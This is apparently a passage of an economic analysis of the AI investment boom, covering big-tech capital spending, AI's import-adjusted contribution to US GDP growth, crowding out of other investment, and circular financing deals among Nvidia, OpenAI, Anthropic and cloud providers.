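A stronger test would compare the same industry in countries where workers use different amounts of AI, much as the BEA study compared states. Europe has suitable data on use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of businesses using AI. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the correlation was 0.86, so the two sources largely agree on where AI use is high. But the worker survey does not record how often people use AI, and its question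 also covers tools other than LLMs.

### Where national accounts record the gains

Comparisons between countries can also mislead because the country that sells AI may record more of the gain than the country that uses it. Suppose a German consultancy pays an American AI company $1 million a year and uses its AI to sell an extra $1.5 million of advice a year with the same staff. Germany's GDP rises by $0.5 million because the subscription is an import, while US GDP rises by up to $1 million, even though the workers who became more productive are in Germany.

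The American figures may also be too high for a reason unrelated to AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes a possible error in how the United States counts workers. Employers give BLS a headcount that includes unauthorized immigrants, but statisticians later adjust the total to match state unemployment insurance records. Those records require names and Social Security numbers, so they leave out many unauthorized immigrants who are still working. Recorded hours would then be too low, which would make output per hour too high.

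A steady undercount of hours would not affect measured productivity growth, but the institute thinks the undercount may have grown in 2024 and 2025. If the share of hours missed rose by 0.2 percentage point a year, measured productivity growth would be about 0.2 point too high, which is roughly as much as AI has plausibly added so far.

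## How much is being invested in AI, and by how few companies?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips (capital expenditure) in 2025, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Most of this spending now goes to data centers. It is large even compared with US GDP, but it has added much less than its full amount to economic growth because most of the equipment is imported.

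### Spending, plans and commitments

The four companies' capital expenditure was $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table also shows each company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The free cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
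|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | **−$26 billion** |

In January, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $640 billion in 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect significantly more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together could spend a trillion dollars that year.

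By late October 2026, these four companies and Oracle had contracts committing them to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the total. The count leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), so it does not cover everything the companies owe.

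Adding commitments to planned spending would count some of the same money twice. If Alphabet orders $10 billion of servers for delivery in 2027, the order counts as a commitment today and as capital expenditure next year. The $3 trillion also covers a much longer period than the annual plans. If the leases were spread evenly over 20 years, for example, they would cost $65 billion a year, less than Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter alone.

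Some of this money is not for AI. The commitments include consumer devices at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for robots and satellites. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board.

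No company publishes a full split between AI and other spending, so the non-AI share can only be estimated roughly. Amazon's cloud business accounted for 65 percent of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter. The other 35 percent equals about an eighth of the four companies' total, so at least that much of the total probably had little to do with AI. The true non-AI share is higher, because their data centers also run ordinary websites and databases.

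Another approach is to count only spending above the earlier trend as AI spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, which is 1.3 points above the 2015 to 2022 trend. By that measure, almost half of the spending is not for AI. But Furman's figures cover all US businesses, including those replacing office laptops, so the non-AI share is probably lower at the four big companies.

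### How large is that for the economy?

Furman puts investment in data centers and their equipment at 2.5 percent of GDP, or about $840 billion a year. All other private investment is 16.1 percent of GDP, so data centers and their equipment make up about 13 percent of private investment. They make up about a sixth of business investment, which excludes housing (roughly 4 percent of GDP).

Multiplied by four, the four companies' third-quarter spending also happens to be $840 billion. But the company figure includes warehouses and foreign data centers, while Furman's covers all investment in this equipment in the United States.

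The AI building boom has already passed the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s as a share of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that this construction will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the railroad or highway booms, but it would require spending well above today's level for several years, which is far from certain.

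### A few companies at every stage

The supply chain begins with chips. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI processors, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced processors for all three. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and an even larger share of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

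The next stage is the data centers. The four companies do not report their spending by country, but if two thirds of their 2026 spending is in the United States and an eighth of that goes to things like warehouses, the rest would make up about half of the national $840 billion. Their influence is greater than that share because other investors also construct buildings for them to lease. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished data centers starting in 2028 and 2029. Soto and colleagues warn that capital expenditure could increasingly understate investment in AI as such leases become more common.

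A few AI labs then use much of this capacity to train and run models. Carollo and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) as the dominant US developers. Fewer than 6 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data pay for platforms associated with open-source models, the main alternative.

Some companies work at several of these stages, so the industry is more concentrated than it looks from a list of companies. Alphabet designs chips, owns data centers and trains models, and it has begun to sell its chips to others. Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. If one of these companies cut back, it could affect several stages at once.

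### Cash and borrowing

For most of the boom, the big technology companies paid for data centers with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online retail, and they still pay for most of them that way. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $165 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cash from their operations covered nearly three quarters of that, leaving a shortfall of about $45 billion. Microsoft covered all of its own spending and had $18.6 billion left.

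A single quarter's figures can exaggerate the change. Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up a stock of chips for sale. Over the past 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, but it was 70 percent lower than a year earlier. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion. The rating agency S&P expects six large data-center companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

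These companies are borrowing as well, though a company can also cover a cash shortfall from its savings. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). Some projects rely almost entirely on debt. For example, lenders provided $26 billion for a $29 billion expansion of a Meta data center.

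### Counting imports

GDP excludes imports, so the boom's effect on GDP depends on how much of the spending goes abroad. Furman assumes that about 90 percent of the value of computers is imported, compared with 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, of which $90,000 is the cost of the imported machine and $10,000 goes to the American firm that sells and installs it. Investment rises by $100,000, but GDP rises by only $10,000. A gross figure, which counts investment without subtracting imports, overstates the server's effect on GDP tenfold.

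Timing can make quarterly figures misleading even after subtracting imports. The table shows what happens if the server arrives in September and stays in a warehouse until the installer puts it in a data center in October.

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in equipment | 0 | +$100,000 |
| Change in inventories | +$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| Imports, subtracted | −$90,000 | 0 |
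| **Effect on GDP** | **0** | **+$10,000** |
| Equipment minus imports, without inventories | −$90,000 | +$100,000 |

Most estimates of AI's contribution leave out inventories, as the last row does. They therefore show a large loss in one quarter and a large gain in the next, when the true effect was small in both.

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment reduced US growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were buying ahead of new tariffs. That figure leaves out the increase in investment or inventories from the same imported servers, which was about as large, so buying them did not make the economy smaller.

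### How much GDP growth comes from the building?

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. At that rate, a category that makes up 1 percent of GDP adds about 0.4 percentage point to growth. Software investment grew 9.6 percent and consumer spending 3.8 percent. Consumer spending is about two thirds of the economy, so it added about 2.5 points, several times as much as computers did, even before imports are subtracted from the computer figure.

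The first estimate put GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3 percent. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that stronger investment in AI and software was one of the main reasons for the revision, along with consumer spending. But the estimate of imports rose too. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the quarter as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution, not counting buildings, was close to zero.

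Soto and colleagues use a broader method, adding the contributions of software, data center construction, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. They find a meaningful net contribution to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, mostly from software and computers. The contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter and was much smaller when imports jumped.

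Their method probably leaves the contribution too high. Because some imported computers go to households, they subtract only part of the imports:

weight on imports = imports of capital goods ÷ (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

The weight is an average for all kinds of goods. If capital goods make up 60 percent of the two categories, the method subtracts only 60 percent of computer imports, although nearly all imported servers go to businesses. It also doesn't subtract separately imported semiconductors. Chinn's method subtracts too much, because it includes all semiconductors, even those that go into cars and appliances.

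Estimates of AI investment also depend on which categories they include. Software investment was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, so counting all of it credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway. Counting all power facilities also overstates AI investment, since they serve factories and homes too. But none of these estimates includes the networking equipment in data centers, which official figures combine with items such as broadcasting equipment.

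Computers contribute much less to measured GDP growth when imports are subtracted. According to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, investment in computers added an average of 0.4 percentage point to annualized growth in the first three quarters of 2025. A related FRED series, which counts final sales of computers to all buyers minus imports, shows a contribution of 0.01 point for the whole of 2025. In FRED's quarterly figures, this net contribution fell from 0.35 point in the third quarter of 2025 to −0.31 in the fourth, then rose to 0.37 by the second quarter of 2026. It averaged about 0.1 point over the five quarters to mid-2026.

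Furman gets a similar answer from a different method. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy with and without the extra investment that began in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, that investment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of it was imports. In the model, the investment raises GDP by about 0.3 percent, or a little over 0.1 point of growth a year. Furman cautions that this is only one model, and that trade data point to even more imports and so an even smaller effect. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares rose in the AI stock boom brings the estimated effect on GDP to 0.6 percent.

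A reasonable estimate, with some allowance for software, is that building for AI has added 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth, or roughly a tenth of the usual rate. Some widely quoted figures are far higher. Wells writes that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure does not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues showed how much of the early-2025 contribution disappears once imports are subtracted.

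Shares of growth are also easy to misread. Suppose GDP grows by 1 percent, with AI investment adding 0.9 percentage points, consumer spending adding 2 and imports subtracting 1.9. The contribution from AI investment then equals 90 percent of growth, and the contribution from consumer spending equals 200 percent. These shares don't measure how much the economy would have grown without AI investment, because many of the imports would not have happened either.

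### Growth from building and growth from use

Spending on construction adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the four companies spent $740 billion in 2026 and the same amount in 2027, their investment would add nothing to growth in 2027. By contrast, a law firm that learns to prepare contracts in half the time keeps that gain without doubling its spending on AI every year.

These estimates measure only the effect of spending and exclude productivity gains among people who use LLMs. Furman sees early signs of such gains but calls them debatable and not large, and leaves them out of the simulation.

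### Higher prices for chips and software

The boom has also raised prices. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chip and software prices have risen enough to increase the overall inflation rate. Companies may be charging more for software with new AI features, but software prices could also have risen for other reasons.

Memory prices can rise sharply when demand surges, because a few manufacturers make most of the world's supply and a new chip factory takes years to build. When AI companies outbid other customers, there is little spare production for those customers to buy. Wells reports that consumer memory prices recently rose by more than 170 percent in a year. Micron, one of the large producers, decided to stop selling memory to consumers so it could supply bigger customers. Cars, televisions and phones all use memory chips, so people who have never used an LLM pay part of the increase.

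Higher prices also reduce how much computing capacity the extra capital expenditure buys. Some of the 84 percent increase over the past year paid for more expensive memory instead of additional servers. However, the cost of a given amount of computing on AI processors has been falling for years, which has the opposite effect.

### Has AI pushed out other investment?

Private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The decline is clearest in construction. Over the past year, cost-adjusted spending on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power facilities fell 13 percent. Spending on factories fell 22 percent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. Housing investment also fell in the third quarter of 2026.

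In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) argues that AI is the main cause. When the economy is near full employment, there are few idle workers or savings for a boom to draw on, so companies building data centers bid up interest rates and the prices of electricity and chips. Others then cancel or delay their projects, which economists call crowding out.

Higher interest rates affect buildings more than servers because buildings last longer. Suppose a server lasts six years, a building lasts 40, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A simple estimate of the yearly cost of owning each, wear plus interest on the purchase price, is about 21.7 percent of the price for the server and 7.5 percent for the building. If the rate rises to 7 percent, that cost increases by 9 percent for the server and 27 percent for the building. This helps explain how AI spending can keep growing while housing shrinks.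 In Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), Chinn expects AI spending to become more sensitive to interest rates as companies borrow more.

By contrast, Krugman finds that other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, mostly because foreigners invested heavily in the United States. A country can invest only what it saves plus what it borrows from abroad, and net foreign borrowing roughly matches the trade deficit. Furman's data show that the overall trade balance has hardly changed during the AI boom, although imports for AI have surged. Without more money from abroad, the extra investment in AI has to come from higher saving at home or from less investment in other things.

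That makes some crowding out very likely, but its size is uncertain. The fall in other investment equals 0.7 percent of GDP, about half of the extra spending on AI, but AI did not cause all of that fall. Government subsidies for chip and battery plants had pushed factory construction unusually high, and remote work has reduced demand for offices. Housing was already struggling with high interest rates before the AI boom reached its present size, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that weaker housing investment has so far offset the upward pressure that data centers put on rates.

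The decline still matters for how widely productivity gains can spread. At the current size of the economy, 0.7 percent of GDP is about $235 billion a year that businesses and households are not investing in other buildings and equipment. Building fewer offices may do little harm if the old ones are half empty, but a manufacturer that postpones a modern factory gives up a productivity gain unrelated to AI.

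## What is circular financing, and does it overstate demand for AI?

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier, directly or through other firms. Several of the largest companies in the AI boom finance one another this way. This makes chip sales look stronger than they otherwise would, but most of the AI labs' revenue probably comes from ordinary customers. Promises of future spending are a less reliable sign of demand than current sales.

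### A worked example

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab. The money then goes around in three steps:

1. The lab signs a four-year contract to rent computing from a cloud company for $15 billion a year. It pays the first year's bill with the chip maker's $10 billion and $5 billion from its own customers.
2. The cloud company buys $20 billion of chips with the lab's $15 billion and a $5 billion bank loan.
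3. The chip maker receives $20 billion, twice what it invested.

The table shows where each company stands after a year.

| | Revenue | Main asset gained | Remaining obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $20 billion | $10 billion of shares in the lab | None |
| Cloud company | $15 billion | $20 billion of chips | $5 billion loan |
| AI lab | $5 billion | None | $45 billion of rent over three years |

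Only $10 billion of the $20 billion in chip sales came from outside the circle, half from the lab's customers and half from the bank. The other $10 billion was the chip maker's own money returning to it. This can be legal, because the chip maker delivered real chips and the lab used real computing. The loss appears only at the lab, which spent $15 billion to earn $5 billion.

Suppose that in the second year the chip maker and the bank provide no more money, and the lab's customers again pay $5 billion. The lab can pay only a third of its bill. The cloud company struggles to repay its loan and stops buying chips. The chip maker loses its sales just as its shares in the lab lose value. Francis notes in *Is there an AI bubble?* that the International Monetary Fund calls this combination "wrong-way risk".

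If the lab's customers had instead tripled their spending to $15 billion, the lab could have paid the whole bill itself. The chip maker's investment would then look like sensible support for a growing customer.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In turn, OpenAI committed to filling new data centers with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Nvidia described the plan as a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems, which would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. But by February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment" (*Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, The News International, 2026).

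In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a contract, signed in August 2026, to cover up to $105 billion of rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults on leases at a data center site in Ohio. News reports in July had put the guarantee at $250 billion. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the buildings open. The first phase is expected in the year to January 2029, so Nvidia cannot owe anything under the guarantee yet. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

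In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. The guarantee should also help the site's developer borrow, because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. Nvidia can therefore support future chip sales without spending cash now, but it may have to pay if OpenAI runs into financial trouble.

### AMD's warrant and Nvidia's promises to rent

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. At $200 a share, the full award would be worth $32 billion.

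The warrant works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract such a discount from its revenue. A separate investment in the customer does not reduce revenue, so sales can look larger than if the company had given a discount of the same value.

Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies by promising to rent computing capacity from them. CoreWeave, one of these companies, disclosed a contract in September 2025, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to pay through April 2032 for any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. By July 2026, Nvidia had $36 billion of commitments to AI cloud companies that buy its equipment. These companies can take back the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia will therefore pay little unless demand is weak, in which case it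 will have to rent chips that it sold.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, in a deal that closely resembles the worked example. Nvidia says that Anthropic is expanding its use of Microsoft's cloud, which runs Anthropic's Claude models on Nvidia systems. Nvidia's money can therefore pass through Anthropic to Microsoft and return to Nvidia as chip orders.

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent computing to it, sell its models to their cloud customers and compete with it. By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon's investment would cover about a sixth of that, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

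Anthropic has also promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, as Sean reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but pays only as the suppliers make it available.

Some suppliers also provide credit. The chip company Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic adds the 9 percent annual interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

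Outsiders can't easily add up these arrangements. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 financial or supply relationships. The two sides named each other in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue could be circular?

In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and sold $177.8 billion of products. If all of that money had come back as orders, it would have accounted for 24 percent of Nvidia's sales.

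The true share is probably below 24 percent, because some of the companies may not be Nvidia's customers and others have not yet spent the money. But it could be higher, because a company with an investment or guarantee from Nvidia can often borrow more from others, and Nvidia's earlier investments may also have paid for some of the orders.

The investments matter more for Nvidia's growth. Nvidia spent $1.2 billion on shares in the same six months of 2025, so its spending on them rose by about $41 billion, while its revenue rose by $87 billion. The extra investment equaled nearly half of the extra revenue, although nobody knows how much of it returned as orders.

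According to Francis, Huang rejected the charge of circularity in September 2026, arguing that Nvidia invests only a little and gets far more back. An investment equal to 24 percent of sales is not small, but Huang is right that most of Nvidia's sales do not depend on its own money. In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia's largest cloud and internet customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Most of these companies pay for the majority of their equipment with cash from their other businesses.

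The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Sales to this group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the largest customers rose by about 70 percent. Circular financing is most likely to matter in this fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business, because the smaller cloud companies are among those Nvidia supports most.

Nvidia's profits also depend on the value of its investments. Gains on its shareholdings made up $23.7 billion, or 17 percent, of its pretax profit in the six months to July. A fall in AI share prices would turn those gains into losses even if chip sales held up.

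### What the labs earn and lose

The table compares the two largest independent AI labs. Their revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | More than $8 billion |
| Net loss, 2025 | $60.4 billion | $42 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.9 billion |

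OpenAI has not published its accounts, but according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, its 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder. These payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue, so money from customers could not have fully covered them.

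The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Revenue therefore covered just under half of its adjusted costs, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders or savings. According to Francis, OpenAI had collected $11 billion by November 10 in a funding round originally planned at $30 billion. That would cover about one more quarterly loss of the same size.

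Anthropic published its accounts before its initial public offering. In November 2026 it sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest such offering on record, the Associated Press reported. Most of its 2025 net loss was a $34 billion accounting charge, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains a similar loss of about $80 billion in 2026. Anthropic had borrowed with notes that lenders could exchange for its shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it had paid nothing extra.

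Comparing Anthropic's computing costs with its revenue is a better way to tell whether it depends on its suppliers' money. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and related infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and those costs were 55 percent of it. Customers therefore paid enough to cover these costs, with about $7 billion left for salaries and other expenses.

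Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of cash. If so, it has spent only about $10 billion more than it earned, and most of the money investors put in has not yet gone back to suppliers. This is strong evidence that circular financing has not funded most of Anthropic's spending so far. OpenAI is a more plausible example of circular financing because it is still losing money.

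### Why OpenAI's revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

In September 2026, news organizations widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full, and that the usual figure was $20 billion lower. The usual figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune.

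Suppose a bank pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of costs because it treats itself as the seller and Amazon as its agent. If it instead recorded only the amount left after Amazon's share, it would report $84 of revenue and no fee, and its profit would be the same.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google $351 million in such fees in 2025, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. That was less than 8 percent of its revenue, so changing the method would have lowered its reported revenue only slightly that year. OpenAI's partners appear to keep a far larger share, $20 billion of $70 billion, or 29 percent. If they kept the same share in the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, still less than Anthropic's $16.9 billion.

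The full amount is the better measure of what customers are willing to pay for AI, while the smaller amount better reflects what the lab can spend on computing.

### How much comes from customers outside the circle?

Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but that share includes purchases by the cloud companies' customers. When an insurer buys Claude through Amazon, for example, the money comes from the insurer. Even a software company that invests in a lab and buys its models may add them to products that outside customers pay for.

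Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Even if both were also suppliers to Anthropic or investors in it, about three quarters of its revenue came from other customers, though some of these smaller customers may have such ties too. OpenAI publishes no similar breakdown, but it sells subscriptions to a very large number of individuals, so the share of its revenue from customers who are neither suppliers nor investors is probably at least as high.

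If 75% of both labs' revenue came from outside customers, those customers paid about $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding startups that pay for AI with investors' money would lower this estimate. For example, a startup might sell a coding assistant for less than it pays Anthropic and cover the difference with venture capital. If such companies accounted for another 25% of the labs' revenue, about $13 billion would remain.

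Both figures show substantial real demand. They are still small next to the $210 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on buildings and equipment in the same quarter. However, that equipment should last for years and also serves many other customers.

### The telecom precedent

Around 2000, the telecom equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent customers money to buy their products. They counted the sales as revenue and later wrote off the loans, as Francis notes. Lucent, for example, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company building a communications network. In 2001 Lucent refused to lend it more money, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy.

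Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Nvidia's financial ties are larger relative to its sales. In July 2026 it held about $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest another $25 billion. With the $36 billion of cloud commitments and $108.5 billion of guarantees, including the one signed in August, the total is about $269 billion, or nearly 90 percent of Nvidia's sales over the previous 12 months.

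The comparison makes Nvidia look riskier than it is, because some of its shareholdings are in companies that are not customers, and the Ohio guarantee builds up gradually and covers 20 years of rent. Nvidia can also absorb much larger losses than Lucent could. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25, so even if its shareholdings became worthless, the loss would equal about four and a half months of profit. But a crisis that wiped out those shareholdings would also reduce its profit.

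Nvidia's shareholdings also differ from Lucent's loans because a company can go bankrupt if it misses a loan payment, but it does not have to repay money it raised by selling shares. The newer deals are closer to the telecom loans, since Broadcom's notes are debt and Nvidia could have to pay OpenAI's rent under its guarantee.

Nvidia is also waiting longer for payment. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, or about 60 days of sales, up from 51 days in January. Nvidia sometimes gives customers with good credit ratings up to a year to pay for equipment in large data centers. A rise in unpaid bills can be an early sign that a supplier is lending to maintain sales, but it can also happen when a company delivers more of its products late in a quarter.

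### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers in other industries commonly finance their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and makers of expensive industrial equipment often do the same for their customers. Such loans are usually safe if the buyer has enough income from other sources to repay them, and the same test applies to an AI lab.

Suppliers may also be well placed to judge the risk. A lab needs land, power and buildings years before they earn any money, and a young company without a credit rating may struggle to get a long lease. Nvidia has plenty of cash and can see how quickly customers are ordering chips, so it can back projects that ordinary lenders would reject because they know less about the industry.

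Some of the deals also limit the supplier's risk. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. AMD gives AMD shares to OpenAI only as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. But a supplier that needs a customer's orders has a reason to keep funding it after other investors have lost confidence. *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) compares Nvidia's financing of its customers to a Jenga tower.

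The strongest defense of circular financing is that demand from paying customers has grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. However, Anthropic's revenue rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, and OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly changed between September and November.

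### Promises of future spending

Current revenue is much better evidence of demand than the labs' spending commitments, which have grown even faster than revenue. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing purchases that it could not cancel. By November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Some of these are easier to end than others, such as its contracts with SpaceX, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice.

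About half of the $895 billion falls due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $110 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. That revenue would have to grow by around 60 percent to cover these bills, before paying staff or any other costs. This is possible for a company growing so quickly, but most of its large customers have no long-term contracts and can stop buying at any time.

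The same expected demand can also appear in several companies' order books. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Microsoft, Microsoft can count the contract as future sales and order chips from Nvidia. Nvidia then orders memory and manufacturing capacity from its own suppliers. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The contracts are real, but they all depend partly on the same future customers, so adding them together would count the same demand several times. This is one reason the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) is right to warn that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge.

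## Could a fall in AI spending cause a recession or a financial crisis?

A fall in AI spending would probably not cause a US recession on its own, because American companies import most of the equipment in their data centers. A recession becomes likely if share prices also fall heavily and people spend less because their savings have shrunk. A financial crisis would require large losses at lenders that had themselves borrowed heavily. A crisis looks less likely than a recession, but regulators can't see all of the lending involved.

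### How share prices and spending support each other

High share prices make it cheap to raise money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. At half the price, the same shares would have raised about $40 billion. When an AI lab spends this money on computing, the money becomes revenue for cloud companies and then for chip makers. Their profits and share prices rise, and investors become more willing to fund the next round of spending. Lenders also gain confidence, because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay a loan.

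The same steps work in reverse. If share prices fall, labs raise less money and rent less computing power. Cloud companies then order fewer chips, which lowers chip makers' profits and pushes share prices down further.

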